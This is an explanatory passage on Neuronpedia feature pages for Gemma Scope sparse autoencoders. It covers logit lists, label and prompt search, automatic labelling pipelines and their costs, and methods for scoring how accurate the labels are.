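A logit score is good for ranking tokens, but it doesn't measure how much a latent raises a token's logit in a real run. The latent's effect also grows with how strongly it fires, and the model rescales the residual stream just before applying the output matrix. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) includes this rescaling in its version of the calculation.

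The larger omission is the effect a latent has through later layers. The browser latent is at layer 9 of 42, so the calculation skips 32 layers that could use it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* treats the top 20 tokens as a faithful explanation of a latent's role. Bloom and Lin were more careful, warning that a latent's direct contribution to the logits doesn't capture its whole effect. Their warning matters more for latents in early layers, because few layers follow a latent near the end of the model.

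*Query Lens*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to fill this gap by following a latent's influence through later parts of the model. The ordinary calculation produced random symbols for one latent, but this method showed that it was about food. A meaningless logit list is therefore weak evidence against a label. The Gemma 3 latent from the table has a label that mentions dashboard projects, but its top tokens include "Resolved", "tidy" and a Korean word for clothes. The label could be wrong, or the latent could affect the output through later layers.

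The top ten tokens can also misrepresent a pattern that covers thousands. Bloom and Lin studied a latent in GPT-2 Small that seemed, from its top ten, to promote two-letter capitalised tokens. When they plotted the scores for the whole vocabulary, they found that it promoted all sorts of tokens in capitals. Another latent looked obscure on its page, but the full plot showed that it favoured tokens without a leading space.

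Finally, the logits show which tokens a latent promotes, which can differ from what makes it fire. A third GPT-2 latent promoted "Mr" and men's names, but Bloom and Lin thought it often fired on punctuation after a word like "he" or "his". To see what makes a latent fire, a reader has to go back to the top activations and the test box.

### Similar latents

The page also lists the latents whose directions are closest to this one, measured by cosine similarity:

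$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

A value of 1 means two latents point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. This is a quick way to look for the results of feature splitting. If another latent in the dictionary responds to Firefox, or to chrome as a metal, it may well appear here. According to Neuronpedia's *Inference Server* documentation, the tool compares latents only within one SAE, so it won't find a related latent at another layer.

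### Searching by label

Most visitors start with a concept but don't know the index number of a matching feature. Neuronpedia offers several ways to find it, and they differ mainly in what they compare.

| Way in | What it uses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label search | The meaning of the label's text | Latents with wrong, vague or missing labels |
| Prompt search | Activations on the user's text | Latents that don't fire strongly on that text |
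| Top latents per token | Activations on each token, in one dictionary | Related latents in other dictionaries |
| Lists and comments | Other users' choices | Anything nobody has looked at |
| Random page | Chance | Almost everything, on any one draw |

To search labels, Neuronpedia uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn the query into 256 numbers that represent its meaning, then finds labels with similar numbers. A search for "cat" can therefore return latents labelled "feline" or "tabby". Users can limit the search to a release, a model or particular dictionaries.

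This search does not check what the latent does, so a wrong label brings the latent up for people who want something else and hides it from people looking for it. A search for "Firefox" could return the browser latent because of its first label, even if the latent never fires on that word.

Some labels are nearly useless for search. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page lists recent output from the method that produced the browser latent's second label. One Gemma 3 latent there is labeled "M" and shown with a passage about monogamy, but a search for "monogamy" is unlikely to find it. For another latent, the language model returned its full reasoning instead of an answer, and the site stored several hundred words of it as the label. If a label search finds nothing, no label resembled the query, but the model may still have a latent for the concept.

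### Searching by prompt

Prompt search, which Neuronpedia calls "Search via Inference", avoids this problem. The user enters a text, and Neuronpedia runs it through the model and ranks the latents by how strongly they fire. Latents with bad or missing labels appear in the results as easily as those with good labels. A latent that fires too rarely to have fired in the page's sample can also appear, as long as it fires on the user's text. Labels can still mislead users when they choose which result to open.

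Neuronpedia's guide uses a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations* as an example. After the user selects the two words of the title and searches again, the top result is a latent that fires on "Great". A weakness of this method is that someone interested in Victorian novels gets a latent for a common adjective, because a sentence activates latents for its individual words and grammar as well as its subject.

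Ranking by strength makes this worse, since a latent that fires strongly on almost everything can outrank a weaker one that fits the concept. The search also misses any latent that fires only when the concept is worded differently. A more careful user would try several texts that share only the concept, keep the latents that fire on all of them, and discard those that also fire on similar texts without it.

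In April 2025 Neuronpedia added a search for the top latents on each token. Lin's demonstration uses a text about Magna Carta, in which the most frequent latent fires on 14 tokens and has a label about historical references. Users can hover over a token to see its latents, hide the artificial token that marks the beginning of a text (its activations are often huge), and set a density limit to remove latents that fire too often. This limit can hide the latent a user is looking for. Lin had to raise it to find the latent for "z" words, because a general latent fires more often than a specific one.

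This search covers one dictionary at a time. The first release has 252 dictionaries for the base 9B model at the standard widths (42 layers, three sites and two widths), so checking a text against all of them would take 252 searches. Ordinary prompt search can cover every layer of a set at once, so it would take six searches if the site had all 252 dictionaries.

Both kinds of search need a server with the right model loaded, so Neuronpedia can't offer them for every dictionary it displays. Neuronpedia saves search results so they load instantly the next time, but other people can see them only if the user shares the link. It doesn't save tests of a single latent.

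### Lists and random pages

Users can bookmark latents, comment on them and collect them in lists to share. Bloom used such lists to present his findings on GPT-2 Small. A list made by someone who has tested its latents is a better guide than a label search, but people have listed or commented on only a tiny part of Gemma Scope. The browser latent, the "label" latent and the Gemma 3 latent are in no lists and have no comments.

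The random button is the least efficient way to find a concept but the best way to judge a dictionary, because lists and label searches over-represent latents that somebody found interesting or that have a readable label. Twenty random pages give a fairer idea of how many latents are obscure.

### The API and bulk exports

Researchers who need more than a few pages can fetch them with a program. Adding `/api/feature/` after the site name in a page's address returns the page's data as JSON. Other requests run the searches described above, test one latent on a batch of texts, or return a latent's direction as raw numbers.

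Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* guide recommends bulk downloads for whole dictionaries. It offers full exports for some SAEs and says the team can usually supply others within 48 hours of an email. A private copy of the site can import this data, but label search there requires an OpenAI key.

A researcher can also search the passages stored in the exports for every latent that fires on "Firefox", without using labels or running the model. This search would miss any latent that never fired in the original sample of a few million tokens.

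## How are the automatic labels written?

Language models write most labels on Neuronpedia from a handful of short passages and sometimes a list of output tokens. Researchers call this process auto-interp and the model that writes the label the explainer. For Gemma Scope, the explainer has usually been a small commercial model such as GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It has access only to the material in its prompt, not to Gemma's internals.

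The pipeline has five steps:

1. Run a sample of text through the Gemma model and the SAE.
2. Record how strongly each latent fires on each token.
3. Choose some passages on which the latent fires.
4. Put the passages in a prompt and ask the explainer what they have in common.
5. Store the short answer as the label, along with the names of the method and the explainer.

The sample of text determines which latents can get a label, because a latent that never fires on it provides no passages to describe. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, through Gemma 2 9B. In the model's SAEs with 131,000 latents, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer never fired. When they used the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1%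 never fired.

### Tokens listed with their activations

Neuronpedia's oldest method for Gemma Scope adapts the one that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used on GPT-2's neurons in 2023. The explainer receives each passage with one token per line, followed by a tab and the latent's activation on that token. In a made-up passage for a latent for web browsers, "in" might have an activation of 0, "Chrome" 9 and "and" 0. The explainer then describes what the tokens with high activations have in common.

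Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page shows that Lin kept OpenAI's default prompts and added support for newer explainers. GPT-4o mini wrote many of the resulting labels. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) chose the same explainer so that their labels would be comparable with Neuronpedia's.

These labels tend to be wordy. The label for one latent in layer 17 of Gemma 2 9B begins "references to the United Kingdom, including mentions of specific UK locations". Labels also depend on which model writes them. For one latent in a dictionary for the original Gemma 2B, GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", while GPT-4o mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations". The sample passage on the page comes from a citation of the journal *Science of the Total Environment*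 and doesn't clearly support either label.

### Whole passages with the firing tokens marked

In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found a more natural format that leaves each passage as ordinary text and puts double angle brackets around the tokens on which the latent fires. The activations can be listed after the passage. The prompt also includes worked examples. In one, the passages contain phrases such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the answer is about common idioms that convey positive sentiment.

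One version of this method uses the latent's top 20 passages. EleutherAI compared it with versions that used the top 10 or 40, and with others that sampled passages from the latent's whole range of activations. Labels based on only the top passages were narrow and missed many of the latent's weaker activations.

Labels written from a wider sample of passages were better on average than labels written from the top passages alone, but weak and noisy examples in the wider sample can obscure a clear pattern. Paulo and colleagues describe an example of each result. For one latent, the explainer used the top passages to write a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Its label from a wider sample also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character, and matched the latent's behaviour better. For the other latent, the top passages gave a clear label about food and leftovers,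 which was better than the muddled label about prepositions, articles and possession that came from the wider sample.

For their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, sampled from across the range. Together with Neuronpedia, they released labels for three sets of Gemma 2 9B dictionaries: the residual stream at widths of 16,000 and 131,000, and the MLP outputs at 16,000. They also tried having the explainer reason step by step, but this took much longer and did not noticeably improve the labels.

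### Adding output tokens and the token after the peak

Both formats focus on the text where a latent fires, so they can miss what the latent helps the model predict. In May 2025, Neuronpedia added the latent's top logits and a request for brevity to the older prompt. Its *np_token-act-pair-logits* page lists some of the resulting labels for a Gemma 2 2B transcoder. They are shorter and include "Legal citations", "code" and, for one latent, "unclear".

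Lin introduced a more thorough redesign in June 2025. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page, the method is an attempt to replicate the labelling that Anthropic used in its research on attribution graphs. The explainer receives:

- the token on which the latent fires most strongly in each passage (the peak);
- the token that comes immediately after each peak;
- the ten output tokens that the latent's direction promotes most;
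- a snippet of 24 tokens around each peak.

Lin asks the explainer for a very short answer and gives it examples of padding to avoid. Code then tidies the answer. If the tokens after the peaks share a pattern, the label should be "say" followed by that pattern. Lin gives three examples from the Gemma 2 2B transcoders.

| Latent | Label from the older method | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, 5943 | A mix of locations, political words and code | "cities" |
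| Layer 20, 14110 | "citation numbers" | "say 8" |
| Layer 21, 11060 | A 23-word description | "sounds" |

Latent 14110 shows why the following token is useful. Gemma processes text from left to right, so a latent cannot fire because of a token that comes later. If "8" follows every peak, the latent probably has something to do with predicting it. The older method listed the tokens on which the latent fired, with their activations. Using that method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger explainer than GPT-4o mini, identified only citation numbers. The top logits would not have helped, because they were unrelated to 8. The evidence for "say 8" is therefore a pattern in the sampled text, and Lin did not test whether the latent makes the model write "8".

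The explainer based its new label for latent 5943 on the top logits, which were all cities. The old label describes where the latent fires and the new one describes what it promotes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But a reader who sees only "cities" may assume that the latent fires on city names.

Lin ran the method on the roughly 164,000 latents in layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders. The resulting labels became the default in the site's attribution graphs, where long descriptions take up too much room. A simpler variant, described on Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* page, omits the logits.

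Lin acknowledges that the method may do worse on subtle patterns across longer texts, because it requires brevity and often uses lists of tokens instead of their full context. Lin had not found an example, but did not report searching systematically. Paulo and colleagues expected the same problem with their 32-token passages and left latents that respond to such patterns for future work. The risk seems greater for Gemma Scope 2, because some of its pages use 512-token passages, so a 24-token snippet contains less than 5% of the text Gemma processed.

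The label also depends on which explainer model writes it. For latent 1 in a layer 0 dictionary of Gemma 2 2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech", both using the new method. The sample passage contains the phrase "non-consecutively included".

### The November 2025 refresh

In November 2025 Neuronpedia relabelled part of the first Gemma Scope release with another method, np_acts-logits-general. This method gives the explainer much the same material as before but fewer instructions and examples, because a capable model should be able to find the pattern without them. Neuronpedia designed and tested it with "thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

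| Gemma 2 model | Residual stream dictionaries | Layers with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16,000 and 65,000 latents | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
| 9B | 16,000 and 131,000 latents | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | 16,000 and 131,000 latents | 9, 20, 31 |
| 27B (new pages) | 131,000 latents | 10, 22, 34 |

If Neuronpedia relabelled every latent in the first three rows, the refresh covered about 1.6 million latents, or roughly 5% of the release. Older labels may therefore remain on the early layers of the 2B and 9B base models, on the odd-numbered layers, and on all the attention and MLP dictionaries. The list also omits layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B base model, where DeepMind trained its widest range of dictionary sizes. Refreshed pages can keep their old labels too, so the quickest way to tell old labels from new ones is to check the method name beside each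 label.

Neuronpedia has also used the newer method for Gemma Scope 2, where it stored a long passage of reasoning as the label for latent 262094 in a layer 5 transcoder for Gemma 3 27B-IT. The passage, which appears on Neuronpedia's page for the method, repeats the lists that the explainer received and some of the prompt's rules: use 3 to 20 words (a single word is also acceptable), avoid listing tokens, and leave out padding such as "words related to".

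The ten peak tokens for this latent include "Lookout", "something", "DIAG" and four instances of "locked", which seem to come from repeats of the same sentence. The top logits are mostly fragments of Arabic words. The explainer's output suggests punctuation, then declarations, then pairs of words, and stops before reaching a conclusion. These examples may have no common pattern, but a good pipeline would have rejected the output or recorded "unclear".

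Some ordinary labels on the page also break the rules, such as "Mistborn, Stature, blowers", which is just a list of tokens. The choice of explainer may be part of the problem, since a method that gives less guidance depends more on the explainer's ability. Neuronpedia recommends the method for models at least as capable as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but all the recent labels on the page come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lighter version of the model named in the refresh announcement.

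Users who dislike a label can generate another. Neuronpedia's page for latent 78 in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B-IT, for example, shows the label "concept definitions" above a form for choosing a different method and explainer.

### Labels based on what a latent promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a label should describe both the text that makes a latent fire and the latent's effect on the output. Their example is a latent that fires mainly in competitive financial and business text and promotes the concept of war. Both descriptions are needed to suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

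They tested two ways of labelling a latent by its output. Vocabulary projection uses the calculation behind the logit lists on a feature page, with the model's final rescaling included. GPT-4o mini then describes what the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens have in common. The projection needs only one matrix multiplication per latent and no sample text.

The other method, called token change, runs the model. The researchers took 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and recorded the logits at every position. They then held the latent at a high activation and recorded them again. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, they calculated the average change:

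$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_{t,i}^{\text{high}} - \ell_{t,i}\right)$$

Here ℓ is the token's logit at position *i*, and *N* is the number of positions, about 1,000. GPT-4o mini labels the latent from the 20 tokens at each end of the list. Unlike vocabulary projection, this method captures effects that pass through later layers.

The study compared these labels with ones based on top activations, most of which came from Neuronpedia. It covered 4,160 latents from Gemma Scope's residual stream and MLP dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and latents or neurons from GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One test measured whether sentences written to fit a label made the latent fire more than neutral sentences did. The other test used steering. A judge model read three sets of text, each generated with a different latent turned up, and had to pick the set that matched the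 label.

Labels based on top activations did better on the first test, and output-based labels did better on the second, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 points. Combining all three kinds of evidence worked best. For Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. The two output-based methods, which take less compute, also described inputs fairly well. On Gemma 2's residual stream, combining the two came within 3.5 points of the top-activation labels.

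On the steering test, where guessing would score 33%, the best results were about 66% for residual stream latents and only 45% to 50% for MLP latents. The researchers describe this test as fairly noisy. Output-based labels are also inherently limited because they can describe only what the vocabulary can express. For example, a latent that tracks a token's position in the text might not promote any particular words.

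The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma Scope latents, using vocabulary projection for the output side.

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Output label more general than the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They included only labels that had passed both tests, so the real share of unrelated pairs may well be higher.

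Output-based labels can also cover latents that the usual pipeline cannot. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of latents were "dead", meaning they never fired in the sample. The researchers took 1,850 such latents and wrote prompts based on their output labels and promoted tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream latents and 9% of the MLP ones. In most successful cases, a single word or word fragment after the start-of-text marker was enough. These latents can therefore fire, but two-token prompts are so unlike normal text that the result is little evidence of whether the latents matter in everyday use.

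Neuronpedia's newer methods follow part of this advice by combining top activations with top logits, but they use ten promoted tokens instead of 50 and no suppressed ones. The study came out before these methods, so it did not test them. In EleutherAI's earlier tests on GPT-2 and Llama, giving the explainer extra information, including top logits, did not significantly improve the labels' scores. But those scores measured only how well a label predicted where a latent fires, so they would not have reflected any improvement in describing its output.

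### Labels from the direction alone

In 2026 several groups tried to label latents without choosing any passages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns an activation into ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of the activation, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from it.

Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer for Gemma 3 27B-IT a latent's direction instead of an activation. It produced "passable" descriptions for some latents, and these sometimes matched the latents' top activations and existing labels. This is surprising because an activation normally combines many directions. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* points out that the verbalizer had probably never received a single direction by itself in training.

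Lin and Chanin suggest that the verbalizer is cheaper to run than a leading commercial model and that nobody has to decide which passages to show or how to word the request. It might also detect something that a comparison of text snippets would miss. But they call the experiment "super unscientific" and say they have no idea why it sometimes works. They also warn that these tools can confabulate wrong explanations. Neuronpedia offers the results through a separate button marked "Explain With NLA".

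Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models specifically for this job. They inserted a latent's direction into Gemma 3 while it processed a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:", and trained the later layers to complete the sentence with the latent's Neuronpedia label. At each of the last few tokens of the prompt, they changed the model's vector **h** to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

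where **v̂** is the latent's direction scaled to length 1, *n̄* is the average length of the vectors at those tokens, and α is usually 0.2. The added vector is therefore a fifth as long as a typical vector at that point in the model.

Many existing labels were unreliable, so another language model first filtered out the poor ones. The best version, trained on 48,000 labels for layer 16 of the 27B model, agreed with Neuronpedia on 52% of unseen latents that met the same quality standard. It agreed on 81% of a stricter selection from the start of the dictionary, where Matryoshka training tends to put general latents. Without training on labels, Gemma agreed on less than 3% of either set. Results were much worse in smaller models and at later layers. At layer 22 of the 1B model, agreement on the standard set never exceeded 6%.

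These figures measure agreement with Neuronpedia, not accuracy, and the judge accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the original. The new label sometimes looks better. For example, Neuronpedia labeled one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its peak token was always "forever", and the trained model labeled it "forever". Still, the training labels came from the ordinary pipeline, so the model can learn that pipeline's mistakes, and it can't be trained until those labels exist.

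*VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ties a dictionary's directions to the model's vocabulary while training the SAE, instead of naming them afterwards. This would not help with Gemma Scope's existing dictionaries, which DeepMind trained without such a link.

### What a million labels cost

EleutherAI estimated labeling costs at July 2024 prices, with prompts averaging about 960 tokens and answers about 30. Paulo and colleagues gave a similar estimate for their 40-passage method. The table also scales these rates to the two Gemma Scope releases, using 30 million latents for the first and the 64 million that Neuronpedia reported for Gemma 3.

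| Explainer | Per million latents | First release | Gemma 3 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $160 | $4,800 | About $10,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | $200 | $6,000 | About $13,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | $102,000 | About $218,000 |

These figures cover only the explainer. Collecting the activations costs extra, and prices have changed since 2024, but the price gap gives a small grant-funded team a clear reason to use cheap explainers. Among capable models, choosing a cheaper one may also reduce label quality only modestly. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little better than Llama's, although they had not tuned their prompts for Claude.

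Checking the labels costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues put the price of one scoring method at $676 per 100,000 latents, with Llama as the judge and 100 passages per latent. That is more than 30 times the price of writing the labels. Latent 78's page shows "No Scores" below the label "concept definitions".

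## How accurate are the labels when they are scored?

Most Gemma Scope labels probably have no score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found stored scoring runs for only 12 of the first 1,200 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The evidence on accuracy therefore comes from samples. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, a language model given a typical label could tell text that activates the latent from text that doesn't about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The tests used equal amounts of both kinds of text, but a latent rarely fires on ordinary text.

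### What each score rewards

Simulation scoring is the oldest method. A language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between its predictions *s* and the true activations *a*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Suppose the web browser latent from layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B-IT fires only on "Chrome". Its activations on the four tokens of "use Chrome or Firefox" might be 0, 8, 0 and 0. The model could predict exactly those values from a label that mentions only Chrome, and the label would score 1. If the label mentioned both browsers, the model would probably predict 0, 8, 0 and 8, for a score of 0.58. A label that is too broad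 therefore scores lower in simulation, as long as the test text includes the extra cases.

Detection is simpler. A judge model reads the label and a whole passage and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. The score is the judge's average accuracy on the two kinds of passage:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{fires}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{silent})\big]$$

Fuzzing uses the same formula, but each passage has some tokens marked and the judge decides whether those tokens fit the label. A label therefore scores well on detection if it describes the right kind of passage, and on fuzzing if it describes the right tokens. Neither score is likely to expose the mistake about Firefox. Both labels correctly match "use Chrome or Firefox", and the broader one fails only on a passage about Firefox that doesn't activate the feature. A random sample of non-activating passages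 may well not include one.

Embedding scoring needs no judge. A small model turns the label *z* and each passage into vectors, and the score is the chance that a firing passage *x*⁺ is closer to the label than a silent passage *x*⁻:

$$P\big[\cos(e(z), e(x^+)) > \cos(e(z), e(x^-))\big]$$

This rewards labels that share a topic with the text and does badly with grammar.

Intervention scoring tests a latent's effect on the output. The model continues a prompt once normally, giving text *g*, and once with the latent turned up, giving text *i*. The score measures how much easier the label is to guess from the second text:

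$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

A very strong intervention can make any output easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues, who introduced this score, compare only interventions that shift the model's output probabilities by the same average amount.

The table gives their cost estimates, which use Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and each score's rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

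| Score | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | About $50 | 0.32 |

The same label can score high on one test and low on another. At layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, the label for latent 281 describes web addresses that contain query parameters. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing because the judge could easily tell marked links from other marked words, but only 0.19 on simulation, where a model had to predict which parts of each address made the latent fire. The label for latent 2 at the same layer describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the judge recognised a marked "is" as a good fit, but only 0.43 on detection because the label was too vague about context for the judge to identify the right passages.

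### Why 90% accuracy can mean mostly false alarms

Suppose that a latent fires on 0.1% of tokens, and that its label gives the right answer on 90% of firing tokens and 90% of silent ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, which is better than most labels manage. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the results would be:

| | Latent fires | Latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Label predicts firing | 900 | 99,900 |
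| Label predicts silence | 100 | 899,100 |

The label raises 100,800 alarms and 900 of them are correct, or 0.9%. In general, if the latent fires on a share *p* of tokens and the label is right on a share *s* of firing tokens and *c* of silent ones, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

For the browser latent, which fires on 0.004% of tokens, the same accuracy would give one correct alarm in about 2,800.

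Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens. For half of the positive predictions made from its label to be correct, the label must give a false positive on fewer than one in 1,000 of the tokens where the feature doesn't fire. The usual tests use far too few examples to establish this. A label that produces no errors on 100 examples where the feature doesn't fire could still have a true error rate of about 3% on such examples.

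The problem is milder for whole passages, because the latent has many chances to fire in each one. If firings were independent, this latent would fire somewhere in about 3% of 32-token passages, and 23% of the passages flagged using the label would be correct. Firings tend to cluster, so the real share of correct flags would be lower.

One remedy is to adjust the score for how often the latent fires. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports frequency-adjusted versions of the F1 score, which is

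$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* counts correct alarms, *FP* false alarms and *FN* missed firings. In the example, F1 is 0.90 on a balanced sample and 0.018 in ordinary text.

The example assumes that errors are spread evenly over text where the latent doesn't fire, which is too pessimistic for many labels. A judge will rarely mistake a soup recipe for a passage about Chrome. Most of its false alarms will come from related text, which is rare in random samples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also tests labels on up to 50 harder passages, where the latent doesn't fire but another latent with a similar direction does. For the browser latent, these might include passages about Firefox. The harder passages are a better guide for someone choosing between neighbouring latents.

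### Human ratings and simulation on Gemma 2 9B

DeepMind released Gemma Scope with two kinds of evidence that people could interpret its latents. Lieberum and colleagues reproduced both from earlier work by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained at all three sites in layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

For the human ratings, five people judged 405 latents, five from each of 81 SAEs. Raters saw passages from each latent's full range of activations and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responded to a single concept. They also wrote a short description where they could. The three types of SAE received similar ratings. Only 135 of the latents came from JumpReLU SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope. The raters also judged the latents rather than their labels, and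 a latent with one clear meaning can still have a wrong label on its page.

The simulation study was much larger, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote a label for each latent from passages marked with its activations, rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and then used the label to predict the activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations differed little between types of SAE, but individual correlations varied widely among latents from the same type.

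Gemini predicted the activations, which it could no longer see, on the same passages it had used to write the labels. A label that fitted only those passages would therefore still have scored well. The researchers also scored an SAE with random weights. Its average correlation was much lower but clearly above zero, so a positive correlation alone is weak evidence for a label. Lieberum and colleagues warned that researchers had not agreed on a reliable way to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents.

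### Scores on fresh passages

EleutherAI's tests, which Paulo and colleagues first published in 2024, covered more than 500 latents and used separate passages for writing and scoring the labels. The tests scored each label on 100 passages where the latent fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it did not. The table shows median scores for the 131,000-latent residual stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B, with the range of the middle half of scores in brackets.

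| Score | Label written for the latent | Label written for a latent in an untrained SAE | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Embedding | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | Not reported | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

The labels contain information about their latents, since random labels score no better than guessing. But a quarter of the latents' actual labels scored 0.63 or less on detection.

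Accuracy also fell as activations became weaker, especially for labels based only on the strongest passages, though those labels were better at ruling out text where the latent did not fire. For the latent that fires on both "buffer" and "Buffy", the narrow label about buffers scored 0.74 on detection, and the broader one scored 0.93. For the latent about food, the label from the strongest passages scored 0.89, and the muddled one from a wider sample scored 0.54.

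Llama 3.1 70B wrote these labels, but a visitor to Neuronpedia is more likely to read one that GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote from the passages that activate a latent most strongly. The results are therefore only a rough guide to the accuracy of the site's labels. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama's labels scored about as well as human-written ones, which suggests that many latents are hard for both people and models to describe in a sentence.

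A label can also score low because its latent is easier to describe by its effect on the model's output than by the text that activates it. Latent 157 at layer 32 makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its input, and its label scored 0.6 on detection. Across the layer 32 latents in the study, fuzzing scores, which test labels against input text, had a slight negative correlation with intervention scores, which test them against the latent's effects.

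### Does the latent fire on new text?

Detection tests whether a label fits text on which the latent fires. Visitors to a feature page usually want to know whether the latent fires on text that fits the label, for example, whether a latent labeled "harmful requests" fires when somebody makes a harmful request.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tested how often Gemma Scope latents fire on texts similar to those that activate them, without using labels. For each latent, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages on which the latent fired and asked for ten new texts like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

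Of 10,000 latents sampled from a million-latent dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of those had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an auto-interp score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. Chance could account for some of the 82, because each latent had only ten texts. A latent that fires on 80% of similar text overall would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. It would almost never fire on two or fewer, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 23.

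Some texts may have failed to activate a latent because GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor imitations of its known examples. To check, the researchers rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as "indistinguishable" from its known examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

Average sensitivity was lower for larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Paulo and colleagues had found that labels for larger dictionaries score higher on average. Both results can be true because a latent in a large dictionary may fire on a narrower set of texts that is easier to describe, but fail to fire on other texts that fit the description equally well.

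The filters probably make the results look better than they should. They removed latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text. This excluded 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries, including many that may depend on longer contexts.

These sensitivities look far better than the 0.9% rate of correct alarms in the base-rate example, even though both measure how often a latent fires on text that seems to fit it. The new texts closely imitated real examples, so they avoided the loosely related text that produces most false alarms. Labels are less precise than examples, and in early trials, adding machine-written labels to GPT-4.1 mini's instructions made its texts less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, the researchers thought some labels were too general.

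### Forty latents from Gemma Scope 2

A small test of the second suite gave much worse results. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a 2026 forum post, describes trying to improve labels with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. The author picked 40 random latents from the 262,000-latent dictionary at layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B-IT, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Each latent had at least 15 stored passages on which it fired.

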